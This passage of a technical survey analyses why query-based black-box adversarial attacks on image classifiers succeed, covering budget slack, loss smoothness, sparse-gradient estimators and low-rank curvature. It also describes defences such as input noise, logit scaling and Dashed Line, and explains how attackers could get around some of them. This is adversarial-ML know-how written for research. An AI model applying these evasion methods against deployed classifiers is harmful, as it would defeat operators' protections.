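Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step is proportional to the gradient, so the magnitudes of its entries matter as well as their signs. The alignment (cosine similarity) between a gradient and its sign vector is √φ, which is about 0.80 for normally distributed entries. An attacker who keeps only one bit per random direction loses the same factor. If only 1% of the gradient's entries are nonzero and these have equal magnitude, the alignment falls to 0.1.

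The budgets in these experiments are also tighter. Spreading an ℓ2 budget of 5 evenly over the values of an Inception v3 image changes each value by less than 0.01, about a fifth of the ℓ∞ budget. The slack formula then predicts that SignHunter needs about 1,230 groups and 2,460 queries, up from 92 queries. SignHunter's failure rate on Inception v3 rose from 2% to 23%, and Bandits, which can change some pixels more than others, overtook it.

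Changing every pixel by the same amount can work very badly, as it did against an adversarially trained MNIST network. With an ℓ2 budget of 3, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the network still classified 93.8% of the images correctly under SignHunter but only 0.6% under Square Attack. SignHunter could change each pixel by only 0.107, and the network had been trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Square Attack could concentrate its budget on fewer pixels and change them by more than 0.3.

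## Smoothness of the loss and flatness of the decision boundary

Most of the calculations so far treat the loss as linear between the image and the decision boundary. No network's loss is exactly linear over that distance, so they hold only to the extent that the loss is smooth. "Smooth" can mean several things, and a network can be smooth in one sense but not another.

### Lipschitz gradients, local linearity and curvature

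The worst-case bounds assume that the loss L has a Lipschitz gradient, meaning that the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The loss is locally linear around an image x, up to a given distance, if L(x + δ) stays close to L(x) + g·δ for every change δ up to that length, where g is the gradient at x. Curvature is a property only of the boundary between two classes. To define it, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball on each side of the boundary that touches a given boundary point without crossing the boundary, and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, so a plane has κ = 0 and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R.

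A curved loss can have a flat decision boundary. For example, passing a linear function through an S-shaped curve makes the loss curved but keeps the boundary flat. Multiplying a loss by 100 also makes its smoothness constant β 100 times larger without moving the boundary.

Many image classifiers are ReLU networks, built from units that compute max(0, z). The margin between two of their raw scores is linear within each of a huge number of regions, but its gradient jumps at the edges of those regions, so no finite β satisfies the definition. The decision boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at corners, and no ball fits into the sharp side of a corner, so κ is infinite.

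These infinities matter less than they seem to, because an attack takes steps of finite length. Suppose that along some line the loss approximates t² with straight segments, each spanning 0.001 in t. Its slope jumps by only 0.002 at each kink and, like the slope of t², changes by about 2 over a distance of 1. The difference between the two functions is too small to affect an attack with steps of 0.1. The function |t| has only one kink, but its slope jumps from −1 to 1 there, which would affect such an attack.

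### The error in a measured slope

Smoothness makes finite differences accurate. If s is the largest error in a returned loss value, for example from rounding, the error in a slope measured along a unit vector v with step h is at most

βh/2 + 2s/h

The best step is 2√(s/β), which gives an error of at most 2√(sβ). With losses rounded to three decimals (s = 0.0005) and β = 1, the step and the error bound are both about 0.045.

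That guarantee is too weak to explain why attacks work. If the gradient has length 1, the slope along a random direction in a 224 × 224 colour image is typically about 1/388, or 0.0026, so the permitted error is 17 times the slope the attacker wants to measure. The real error can be far smaller if the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, because a random direction usually has only a small component along them. The attacker can then take a longer step, which also reduces the rounding error.

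In a ReLU network, the finite-difference estimate of the slope is exact (apart from rounding) when both queries fall in the same linear region. If the step crosses into another region, the estimate averages the slopes along the step. For example, if the slope is −2 for the first 0.004 of a 0.01 step and −1 for the rest, the estimate is −1.4.

### Keeping old measurements

Smoothness also limits how fast the gradient turns, since a step of length η changes the gradient by at most βη. Ilyas and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.9 between successive gradients, which corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. Two vectors at that angle differ by at least 44% of the length of either one, so the loss is not linear along the path.

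Bandits uses the remaining similarity by keeping a running estimate v of the gradient. At each step, the attacker draws a random direction u and queries the classifier on two copies of the image, one moved slightly along v + δu and the other along v − δu, for a small number δ. The difference between the two losses gives the slope along u. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker adds u times this slope to v and moves the image against v. This way, v retains information from earlier measurements, which NES discards.

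In a simple model, the cosine is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so it falls to 0.81 after two steps and 0.73 after three. The best weighted sum of old and new estimates then has a squared alignment 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.3 times that of the newest estimate alone. An attack with fixed-length steps would progress √5.3 ≈ 2.3 times as fast.

The measured reduction in queries is smaller. On the images where NES succeeded, the version of Bandits that reuses only information from earlier steps cut the average query count by a factor of 1.4 under ℓ∞ and 1.2 under ℓ2. Bandits also moves the image after every two queries, while NES first pools a batch of measurements, so gradient similarity may not explain the whole difference. Nor can it explain most of the gap between attacks and worst-case bounds, because NES reuses no measurements, yet its ℓ∞ average is already 155 times lower than the number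 of queries needed to measure one gradient coordinate by coordinate.

### How flat the boundary has to be

An attacker whose perturbation budget is well above the distance r to the boundary can approach it at a shallow angle, provided the boundary doesn't bend away first. A boundary shaped like a sphere of radius R falls away from its tangent plane by about ε²/(2R) over a sideways distance ε, and this gap must be small compared with r.

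Fawzi and colleagues' condition has the same form. For perturbations within a random m-dimensional subspace, they require

κr ≤ 0.2 · m/d

apart from a factor that is close to 1 when m is large. A linear boundary would be √(d/m) · r away within the subspace, and over that distance the most curved boundary they allow falls away by 0.1r. Under this condition, they prove that the shortest perturbation in the subspace is, with high probability, between about 0.875 and 1.45 times as long as the linear formula predicts.

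The condition is very strict. For m = d/100, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500r. For a ResNet-50 with r = 0.09 and an ℓ2 budget of 5, the same reasoning gives a minimum radius of about 1,400, more than three times the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one (388). But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the formula may also hold for more curved boundaries.

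Because κ is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted the boundaries of three classifiers in planes containing the shortest perturbation and one random direction. The boundaries looked almost straight except at corners where different pairs of classes met. The theorem allows such corners because it treats each pair separately. In one plot, the curvature was low enough to meet the theorem's condition even for m = d/1,000.

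These plots can't rule out strong curvature in a few directions. A boundary that curved sharply in 100 of 150,528 directions would look flat in almost any random slice, and Jetley and colleagues found that networks rely on a relatively small number of highly curved directions. An attacker who searches at random mostly avoids them. In the tests of the √(d/m) law, fooling either VGG network took perturbations 4% longer than predicted in the smallest subspaces. If curvature caused all of that excess, the radius of curvature along typical random directions would be about 1,300r. This figure is rough because the shortest distances in those tests are uncertain.

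Guo and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the loss. They added or subtracted randomly chosen directions from images given to a ResNet-50, kept whichever sign lowered the correct class's probability more, and varied the step size. On average, the probability fell almost linearly with step size, and faster along low-frequency waves than along single pixel values. Some of the individual curves turned upwards, though. Curved functions can have a linear average, as h + h² and h − h² do.

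The 27% of pixel directions that failed both ways also show curvature. If the loss is roughly quadratic along such a direction, a step of 0.2 fails both ways only when the second derivative is at least 10 times the size of the slope. SimBA still works because it skips these directions.

### A linear loss can still be expensive

A linear loss is as smooth as possible. Its β and κ are zero, its gradient is constant, and finite differences have no curvature error. But a gradient estimated from k random measurements still has an alignment of only about √(k/d) with the true gradient.

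A lucky choice of subspace doesn't help the attacker much either. Fawzi and colleagues prove that, for a two-class linear classifier and a random 250-dimensional subspace, the shortest perturbation is between 0.90 and 1.13 times √(d/m) · r with a probability of at least 70%. In a 224 × 224 colour image, an attacker needs about 124,400 random directions with a budget of 1.1r, compared with 1,505 with a budget of 10r. Smoothness makes the budget-slack formula accurate, but the number of queries still depends on the slack.

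### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's loss gives little or misleading information about small changes, even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. The toy classifier from earlier shows how an attack can get around it:

L(x + δ) = 0.30 − 2δ₁ + δ₂ + 2δ₃

If the service rounds this loss to the nearest 0.1, a finite-difference attack with h = 0.01 gets 0.3 on both sides of the image and measures a slope of zero along every coordinate. SimBA with a step of 0.08 can still detect changes in the loss. Subtracting from the second value lowers the loss to 0.2, adding to the first lowers it to 0.1, and subtracting from the third lowers it to −0.1, which changes the label.

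An attack can work even on a rounded loss, whose slope is zero almost everywhere with jumps in between, if the differences it measures are large compared with the disturbance. Rounding, ripples or noise of size s can change a slope measured over a step of length h by up to 2s/h, so a longer step reduces the error. The step can't be too long, though, because the underlying loss must stay roughly monotonic over it.

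### Noise added to every query

Defenders can create a similar effect deliberately. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise of size ν to each value of every submitted image. The noise must be small enough to leave most labels unchanged but large enough to spoil comparisons between queries.

For a linear loss, the noise changes the difference between two queries by about √2 · ν|g|. A random change of length ℓ made by the attacker alters the loss by about ℓ|g|/√d. If both are roughly normal, the attacker sees the correct sign with probability

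1/2 + arctan(ℓ / (ν√(2d))) / π

The table applies this to 224 × 224 colour images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. It treats Square Attack's changes as random directions and assumes that each new square changes half the values it covers.

| Comparison | Length of change | Correct sign, ν = 0.001 | Correct sign, ν = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA, step of 0.2 | 0.2 | 61% | 51% |
| Square Attack, first squares | 6.1 | 97% | 77% |
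| Square Attack, 3-pixel squares | 0.37 | 69% | 52% |

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested both noise levels on a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and up to 20,000 queries. SimBA's success rate fell from 74.4% to 50.4% with ν = 0.001 and to 10.0% with ν = 0.01, consistent with the table. Bandits' success rate fell from 98.4% to 8.4% even with ν = 0.001, probably because the images it compares differ by a much smaller step. With ν = 0.01, the network's accuracy on ordinary images dropped only from 76.1% to 75.5%.

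Averaging repeated queries reduces the noise, but Byun and colleagues object that the average can differ from the true loss when the network is nonlinear. In one of their examples, the loss is |x|² and the average is too high by dν², about 15 for an image of this size with ν = 0.01. This offset is the same for every image, so it cancels when the attacker compares two images. In their other example, a single ReLU unit, averaging smooths the kink. An attacker who averages may therefore face a smoother loss than the original, but needs more queries.

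Noise is also a weaker defence against attackers who already have a good guess at which direction to search. Byun and colleagues found that noise did not effectively stop Subspace Attack, which takes its search directions from reference models.

### Query counts against noisy and scaled scores

Dashtbani and colleagues compared defences on a ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Their own defence multiplies the logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities, by a new random factor at each query, which never changes the predicted label.

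Their published averages cover only successful attacks. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by an approximate average over all images that counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Defence | NES | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.3%; 1,500 | 99.6%; 470 | 100%; 74 | 100%; 310 |
| input noise, ν = 0.01 | 97.0%; 2,300 | 53.2%; 5,000 | 85.9%; 1,500 | 64.5%; 3,800 |
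| noise added to logits | 78.4%; 4,100 | 82.3%; 2,000 | 87.8%; 1,400 | 76.5%; 2,700 |
| logits times 0.5 to 10 | 57.8%; 5,700 | 54.2%; 4,800 | 59.6%; 4,200 | 24.5%; 7,600 |
| logits times 0.5 to 1,000 | 56.9%; 5,800 | 27.5%; 7,300 | 48.5%; 5,200 | 21.4%; 7,900 |

Step size alone doesn't explain these results. NES makes small changes, yet input noise raised its average query count by only about 60%, while Square Attack's rose twentyfold. NES averages 60 random samples per step, which cancels much of the noise. Square Attack accepts or rejects each square after a single comparison, so noise can make one square's loss look too low, and later squares then have to beat that value. Even so, Square Attack needed the fewest queries under every defence in the table.

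Many of its remaining successes needed little information from the scores. With the widest scaling range, successful attacks averaged only 14 queries, so the starting stripes or one of the first few squares must often have been enough. Such successes depend on slack in the budget and the shape of the perturbation, not on a smooth loss.

On CIFAR-10, averaging ten answers per step raised Square Attack's success against input noise from 57% to 83%, with the number of steps capped at 1,000. Against scaling by 0.5 to 10, it helped less, raising success from 40% to 55%. But an attacker may not need to average at all. Scaling multiplies every gap between logits by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio

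(top logit − second logit) / (top logit − third logit)

This ratio is zero exactly where the top two classes tie, so an attacker could use it as the loss. This works whenever the service returns logits, as in Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, or probabilities precise enough to recover the gaps. Their adaptive attack on scaling only averages repeated answers.

### Scores that point the wrong way

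Other defences return misleading scores without adding randomness. Gradient Confusion, by Javeri and colleagues, keeps the predicted label but adjusts the probabilities so that the apparent gradient points away from the true one. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to 1,000 queries, it cut Square Attack's ℓ∞ success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% and SignHunter's from 99.0% to 14.5%.

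The angle between the two gradients doesn't seem large enough to explain this. On ten ImageNet images, Javeri and colleagues measured angles of 24 to 84 degrees, many near 50. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the mean stayed around 25 to 28 degrees. A direction 50 degrees from the true gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with it, far higher than most black-box estimates achieve. By the slack formula, following the false gradient would take only about 2.4 times as many directions. The altered scores probably also distort comparisons over longer steps, which a local angle doesn't measure.

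The theory behind the defence doesn't settle this. One theorem gives an upper bound on the gradient length after a number of attack steps. The defence raises that bound, but this doesn't prove that the attack is slower. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, make the same criticism of the theory behind the random-noise defence. Another theorem by Javeri and colleagues gives a lower bound on how often random search makes a wrong decision, but subtracts an error term proportional to the step size, the dimension d and β/|g|. For an angle of 50 degrees, d = 150,528 and β/|g| = 1 for both the true and the altered loss, the bound is uninformative once the typical change per value exceeds about 0.000002, whereas Square Attack changes values by up to 0.1.

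Reversing the slope of the loss offers little protection if the loss is smooth. One version of Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a 2022 defence, reverses the slope within each of a series of intervals. An attacker can respond by looking for increases instead of decreases. Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line to prevent this by making the reported loss jump between a rising line and a falling one. With their default settings, a true margin of 3.0 appears as 3.90, a margin of 2.8 as 0.96, and a margin of 2.0 as 3.20. An attack that reaches a true margin of 2.8 then rejects every further improvement that doesn't change the label.

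They ran Square Attack on a WideResNet-50 with at most 2,500 queries and recorded the share of images the network still classified correctly.

| Attack rule | No defence | AAA, reversed slopes | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept decreases | 1.6% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| sometimes accept a worse image | 58.1% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

The last rule was the most effective against Dashed Line, but it is a weak attack in general, since it left even the undefended network 58.1% accurate. An attacker who knows the defence's settings could mount a stronger attack by calculating the true margin from each reported score. In the lowest interval, which covers margins from 0 to 6, the falling line produces only values below 1.8 and the rising line only values above it, so the attacker can tell which line a score came from. For example, a reported 0.96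 must come from the falling line, 1.8 − 0.3L, which gives a true margin of L = 2.8. The same calculation works in every other interval, so the attacker could run the ordinary Square Attack on the recovered margins without extra queries.

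## Convergence bounds that adapt to sparse or low-rank structure

The worst-case bounds contain the input dimension d because they allow every direction to matter equally. Two families of theorems replace d with a smaller number. One assumes that only a few derivatives are large, and the other assumes that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions.

### Finding a few large derivatives

A gradient is s-sparse if at most s of its d entries are nonzero. Measuring it one coordinate at a time wastes most of the queries on zeros, but the attacker doesn't know in advance where the nonzero entries are.

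If a gradient has only one nonzero entry, two slopes are enough to find it. For example, if the gradient is (0, 0, 5, 0), the slope along (1, 1, 1, 1) is 5 and the slope along (1, 2, 3, 4) is 15. Their ratio is 3, so the third entry is the nonzero one, and the first slope gives its value, 5. Measuring both slopes takes three queries, including one at the original image. Without noise, three queries would be enough for a large image too.

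For more than one nonzero entry, attackers can use compressed sensing, a family of methods from signal processing that recover a sparse vector from a small number of linear measurements. The attacker measures the slopes along m random directions whose entries are all +1 or −1, then searches for the s-sparse vector that best reproduces those slopes. Many dense vectors fit the measurements equally well. But two different s-sparse vectors differ in at most 2s entries, and with enough random measurements, every vector that sparse leaves a clear trace in the slopes. Only one sparse vector then fits. The number of directions this takes is about

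m ≈ b · s · ln(d/s)

where b is a constant. The logarithm is the price of finding out which s of the d entries matter.

In *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)*, Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2020) built an optimizer on this idea and reported that b ≈ 1 is typically appropriate. With b = 1, estimating a gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image takes about 5,000 queries if the gradient has 1,000 nonzero entries, 730 if it has 100, and 96 if it has 10. Coordinate differences would take 150,529 queries in every case. Still, 5,000 queries for one gradient is nearly three times what NES needs on average for a whole successful ℓ∞ attack on Inception v3.

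The earliest guarantee of this kind was much weaker. In *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization in High Dimensions*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2017) estimated the gradient with the Lasso, which minimizes the misfit to the measurements plus a penalty on the sum of the entries' absolute values. They assumed a convex function with exactly sparse gradients, and their error bound holds only when the number of queries is at least on the order of s² · ln d and at most d. Ignoring constants, that limits s to about 112 for a 224 × 224 colour image.

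Qiu and Tong (2024), in *Gradient Compressed Sensing*, reduced the number of queries per gradient to order s · ln ln(d/s) by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Their method, GraCe, randomly splits the input values into groups small enough that most contain at most one value with a large derivative. It divides each group into a few numbered blocks and uses the ratio of two slopes, as in the example above, to find the block that contains this value. It then discards the other blocks and splits the remaining one more finely. For s = 1,000, the formula gives about 1,600 queries, again ignoring constant factors.

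However, the analysis requires the large derivative to be about 135 times the combined length of all the others in its group. GraCe also needs noise-free answers, because noise can change the ratio and lead it to the wrong block. Qiu and Tong tested it on two synthetic functions with 10,000 variables and on an attack that weakens the connection between two points in a network graph, but not on images. It did very well on the synthetic functions. In the graph attack, it cut the objective to 32.4% of its starting value, compared with 33.8% for the Lasso method.

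### Whether image gradients are sparse enough

ZORO's theory also covers gradients without exact zeros if they are compressible, meaning that the i-th largest entry in magnitude is at most |g|/i^(1/p) for some p between 0 and 1. This is still a strong condition. Summing the squares of these bounds shows that the entries outside the s largest hold less than 1/s of the gradient's squared length, so the 100 largest derivatives must hold more than 99% of it. If the derivatives were normally distributed, the 100 largest of 150,528 would hold about 0.9%.

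Cai and colleagues plotted the sorted gradient entries at 100 points of an ImageNet attack and took their rapid decline as evidence that attack gradients are compressible. But each plotted gradient covers only a random 1,000-dimensional subspace, and sorted values always decline. Among 1,000 independent normal values, the largest is typically about five times the median in magnitude. Ilyas and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they compared how much of each gradient the largest components hold. They found no significant sparsity in pixels or wavelets at 5,000 images.

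Attacks that assume sparsity work on Inception v3, but they don't save queries. *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization* (Cai, Lou and colleagues, 2021) introduced ZO-BCD, which applies ZORO's gradient estimator to one random block of variables at a time. For images, the variables are wavelet coefficients. The table compares ZO-BCD with ZORO and with two attacks that don't use sparsity.

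| Attack | Success rate | Average queries to first success | Average final ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SGD, random directions | 78% | 1,590 | 37.9 |
| ZO-AdaMM, random directions with momentum | 81% | 1,720 | 28.2 |
| ZORO, pixels | 90% | 2,950 | 21.1 |
| ZO-BCD, wavelets | 92% | 2,131 | 14.1 |
| ZO-BCD, large wavelet coefficients only | 96% | 1,662 | 13.7 |

The sparse methods succeeded more often and with smaller changes, which may be partly why they needed more queries. But even the smallest average change in the table, with a length of 13.7, is about 51 times the median boundary distance on this network. At that ratio, the formula for random directions predicts success after about 104 directions, so these results would be possible even if the gradients weren't sparse.

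ZO-BCD's settings also suggest that the attack succeeds without recovering the whole gradient. In one test, Cai and colleagues split 676,353 variables into 4,000 blocks and assumed that 5% of the derivatives were nonzero. Their formula, with the smallest constant they consider, gives about 48 queries per block. The attack averaged 2,109 queries, enough for about 44 blocks, or 1.1% of the variables. When they varied the assumed share of nonzero derivatives from 1% to 10%, the average stayed between 2,086 and 2,440 queries, although the success rate dropped to 86% at 1%.

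### One random step on a quadratic

Attacks that use plain random directions, such as NES, do not explicitly exploit sparsity, but Balasubramanian and Ghadimi (2018) argued in *Zeroth-order Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* that they can still benefit from it. Their proof assumes that if the loss has an s-sparse gradient everywhere, then so does the loss averaged over a Gaussian cloud, whose gradient the random directions estimate. Cai, McKenzie and colleagues showed that this assumption fails whenever the positions of the nonzero entries vary from point to point, because averaging then mixes them.

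Methods that use random directions do seem to benefit from sparsity if the nonzero entries of the gradient stay in the same places. Cai, Lou and colleagues tested one such method on a quadratic function of 20,000 variables that depended on only 200 of them, and it was about as efficient as ZORO and ZO-BCD. It was much worse on a function where the 200 relevant variables changed from point to point.

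The quadratic is easy for random directions because it is flat in almost all of them, and this is the idea behind the theorems about low effective rank. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic:

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its eigenvalues λᵢ are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and for now none of them is negative. The largest is ‖H‖, and their sum is the trace, tr(H). As in the earlier derivation of the factor d, the attacker draws a random normal vector u and moves by −γ(g·u)u. The average drop in the loss is

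γ|g|² − ½γ² · average of (g·u)² uᵀHu

To work out the last average, use the eigenvectors of H as coordinate axes, so that uᵀHu is the sum of λᵢuᵢ². For normal variables, the average of uᵢ⁴ is 3 and the average of uᵢ²uⱼ² is 1 for different i and j. The average of (g·u)²uᵢ² is therefore |g|² + 2gᵢ². Multiplying by λᵢ and adding up gives

tr(H)|g|² + 2gᵀHg ≤ (tr(H) + 2‖H‖) · |g|²

The best step size under this bound is γ = 1/(tr(H) + 2‖H‖), which guarantees an average drop of

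|g|² / (2(tr(H) + 2‖H‖))

A step along the full gradient guarantees a decrease in loss of at least |g|²/(2‖H‖). The guaranteed decrease for the random step is smaller by a factor of tr(H)/‖H‖ + 2, which is the effective rank plus 2. If we know only that no curvature exceeds ‖H‖, the trace could be as large as d‖H‖, which gives the familiar factor of d + 2.

The table gives this factor for d = 150,528 and a largest eigenvalue of 1.

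| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| all equal to 1 | 150,528 | 150,530 |
| 1/√i | 774 | 776 |
| 1/i | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| 1/i² | 1.6 | 3.6 |

By these guarantees, if the eigenvalues are 1/i², a problem that takes ten full-gradient steps takes about 36 random steps, or 73 queries instead of 3 million queries. The attacker can take much longer steps because almost all of the unwanted movement is in directions where the loss hardly curves, even though the random direction is no better aligned with the gradient.

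### The theorems and their assumptions

In *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency*, Yue, Yang and colleagues (2023) sought to explain why attacks succeed within hundreds of steps when theory predicts far more. For convex quadratics, they proved that random steps of size 1/(12 tr(H)) get within τ of the lowest value after order tr(H)/τ queries, treating the distance to the minimum as a constant. If every curvature is at least μ, each step also reduces the excess loss by an average fraction of μ/(24 tr(H)).

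The second guarantee can still depend on the dimension through μ, the smallest curvature. With eigenvalues 1/i², μ is 1/150,528² for a 224 × 224 colour image, and the guarantee allows about 600 billion steps to halve the excess loss. The bound of order tr(H)/τ avoids this problem because it does not contain μ.

For general convex functions, Yue and colleagues use a more complicated algorithm with momentum, and their bound still has a term of order d/τ^(2/7). At τ = 0.01, that term alone is about 560,000 queries before constants. Their nonconvex bound also has a term proportional to d. The fully dimension-free results therefore apply to quadratics but not to neural networks.

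The best-known use of low effective rank is in training. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi et al., 2023) introduced MeZO, which adapts a language model to a new task using only loss values, two per step. On a model with 13 billion weights, it came within 1 percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. MeZO ran for 20,000 steps, 32 times as many as the 625 used for ordinary fine-tuning, whereas the worst-case theory allows for a slowdown in the billions. The two methods used different update rules, so the factor of 32 doesn't measure the effective rank.

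They prove that the slowdown per step is of order (effective rank)/n when each step averages n random directions. The loss needn't be quadratic, but a single matrix of low effective rank must bound the Hessian everywhere within a distance ηdG, where η is the step size and G is the largest gradient length for any training example. Malladi and colleagues say that measuring the effective rank for a large language model would take a prohibitive amount of computation, so they rely on earlier measurements of other networks and on work showing that fine-tuning can succeed within fewer than 200 dimensions. MeZO also depends on a simple text prompt that makes the new task resemble the model's earlier training, so low effective rank may be a feature of well-prepared training problems rather than of neural networks in general.

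*Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2025) weakens the condition on the neighbourhood and studies random steps confined to a subspace with m of the d dimensions. Its bound depends on the subspace's alignment, which measures how much of the Hessian's curvature the subspace captures. On average, a random subspace captures m/d of the trace, whether it consists of randomly chosen coordinates or random combinations of them. One term is then of order (d/m) × effective rank, divided by the number of steps, so it grows as the subspace shrinks. Another term, of order m²/d divided by the number of steps, grows with the subspace. The bound is therefore lowest for a subspace of intermediate size. Park and colleagues confirmed on random quadratics that the number of steps falls in proportion to the alignment.

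*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains MeZO's success without assuming a low-rank Hessian. It analyzes how a training step changes the model's outputs rather than how much it reduces the loss. This change depends on inner products between gradients at different examples, and a random step replaces them with inner products of the gradients' projections onto random directions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, projecting this way roughly preserves the inner products, with an accuracy that depends on the number of directions and not on d. In the paper's analysis, the error also depends on the number of possible outputs. In a test on a LeNet with 29,624 weights, the approximation improved steadily as the number of directions rose from 1 to 125. It was close for similar digits such as 4 and 9, but remained poor for 0 and 1.

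Li and colleagues also point out that a single random estimate is nearly perpendicular to the true gradient. This may not matter in training if the outputs change in the right way. But an attacker has to keep the image close to the original, and perpendicular movement uses up some of the allowed change.

### Curvature over pixels instead of weights

Most of the evidence for low effective rank concerns the Hessian with respect to a model's weights. Yue and colleagues, for example, show its eigenvalues for a linear regression on MNIST and for a three-layer network. But an attacker changes the image, not the weights, so the relevant matrix is the Hessian with respect to the input values. The two matrices describe different functions, so one can have low effective rank when the other doesn't.

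In the ZORO paper, Cai, McKenzie and colleagues plotted the sorted entries of the Hessian with respect to the input at 100 points of an ImageNet attack, again within random 1,000-dimensional subspaces, and found that a few entries were much larger than the rest. Their bound on the curvature error in the measured slopes depends on this property. But a matrix with few large entries can still have a high effective rank. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix has 999 zeros for every nonzero entry, yet all its eigenvalues are equal, so its effective rank is 1,000, the highest possible.

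ReLU networks give a partial reason to expect a low-rank Hessian. Within each linear region, the raw class scores are linear in the input, so the margin between two of them has a Hessian of zero. If the loss is instead the probability of the correct class, its Hessian has rank at most 999 for an ImageNet network, because the loss depends only on the differences among the 1,000 class scores. However, an attack step can cross many regions, and neither calculation includes the changes of slope at their edges. A theorem about attacks would need to bound the curvature over the full length of a step.

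The flat boundary slices that Fawzi and colleagues plotted, and the few strongly curved directions that Jetley and colleagues found, are also consistent with a low effective rank. But both results describe the decision boundary, which can be flat when the loss is curved. A more direct test is to measure the loss's curvature along random directions of length one, which averages tr(H)/d. Dividing this average by the largest curvature and multiplying by d gives the effective rank. If the effective rank were 100 for a 224 × 224 colour image, the average curvature would be about 1/1,505 of the maximum. Measuring curvature over distances as long as the attack's steps would include the effect of the kinks.

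### Why a dimension-free rate can break the budget

Even if image losses have a low effective rank, the convergence theorems don't limit how far the image moves. For an attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget, this makes the query bound depend on the dimension again.

The simplest case is a linear loss, whose Hessian is zero. Suppose an attack takes T random steps of the form −γ(g·u)u. Each step moves the image an average of γ|g| in the useful direction, −g, so the total progress is about γT|g|. But each step also has a typical length of γ|g|√d, nearly all of it perpendicular to g. The perpendicular parts point in unrelated directions, so they add up like the sides of a right triangle. The total length is about

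γ|g| · √(T(d + T))

and the alignment between the total change and −g is

progress / length ≈ √(T/(d + T))

When T is much smaller than d, this is about √(T/d). The step size cancels, so smaller steps don't help. The formula agrees with a lemma by Malladi and colleagues, in which the average of n random estimates has a squared length (d + n − 1)/n times that of the gradient.

Updates that use momentum, changing step sizes or rescaling to fit the budget have the same limit, because they all still produce a combination of the T random directions. No combination can align with the gradient by more than the share of the gradient's length that lies in the span of those directions, which is again about √(T/d). Setting this equal to r/ε gives the earlier formula, T ≈ d · (r/ε)².

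On the quadratic with eigenvalues 1/i², the loss can converge quickly while the perturbation far exceeds the attack's budget. Take a 224 × 224 colour image with a loss of 0.09 and a gradient of length 1, spread evenly over the eigenvectors. The boundary is then about 0.09 away. With the step size of 0.27 from the formula above, one random step lowers the loss by about 0.21 on average, so it will often change the label. But the step's typical length is 0.27 × 388, or about 106, which is more than 20 times an ℓ2 budget of 5. To stay within that budget, the attacker has to combine about 49 random directions. With a budget of only 0.18, twice the boundary distance, the attacker would need about 50,000 steps of this kind, even though the curvature is the same.

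The attacker could add a penalty on the length of the change to the image, as ZOO does by minimizing the squared ℓ2 length plus c times the loss. The squared length curves equally in every direction, so it adds 2 to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. In the same example with c = 1, the largest eigenvalue becomes 3 and the trace about 301,000, which raises the effective rank from 1.6 to about 100,000. A larger c lowers the effective rank, to about 300 when c is 1,000, but then the objective puts less weight on keeping the change small.

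Experiments on speech show a similar trade-off. Cai, Lou and colleagues attacked a classifier of one-second voice commands by changing wavelet coefficients. ZO-BCD needed an average of 2,502 queries with a step size of 0.05. With a step size of 0.02, it needed 3,452, but the perturbation was 6.8 decibels quieter. Changing the sound wave directly took 894 queries, but the added noise was on average louder than the speech.

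An accurate sparse estimate would avoid this problem because it recovers the gradient's direction instead of adding up random movements. For a linear loss and a budget of 1.1 times the boundary distance, compressed sensing could replace the 124,400 random directions calculated earlier with about 5,000 queries, ignoring constant factors, if the gradient had only 1,000 nonzero entries. Low effective rank would not reduce the number of queries here, because a linear loss has no curvature.

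## Cases where the explanations predict different query counts

The explanations all predict few queries for an ordinary ImageNet network with a large budget, so that case is a poor test of them. They disagree more when the budget, the goal, the network or the images change. The table gives their predictions for six such changes, where r is again the boundary distance.

| Change | Budget slack | Low-frequency gradients | Smoothness of the loss |
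|---|---|---|---|
| half the budget | 4 times as many queries | 4 times, because the saving factor stays the same | less than 4 times, because a shorter path is closer to linear |
| a chosen target class | more, by the squared ratio of the distances | no clear change | more still, because the path is longer |
| adversarial training | more | fewer | fewer |
| larger images, same change allowed per value | no change if r stays constant | larger savings from smooth patterns | no prediction |
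| a transformer instead of a convolutional network | depends only on r | fewer for smooth patterns | no prediction |
| labels instead of scores | about 1.6 times as many near the boundary | no clear change | a small increase if the boundary is flat |

Knowing a shared gradient subspace would reduce the number of queries an attacker needs by a constant factor, much as searching only low frequencies does. The query count for a search over signs follows the slack formula, with both distances measured in ℓ∞.

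### Smaller budgets on the same network

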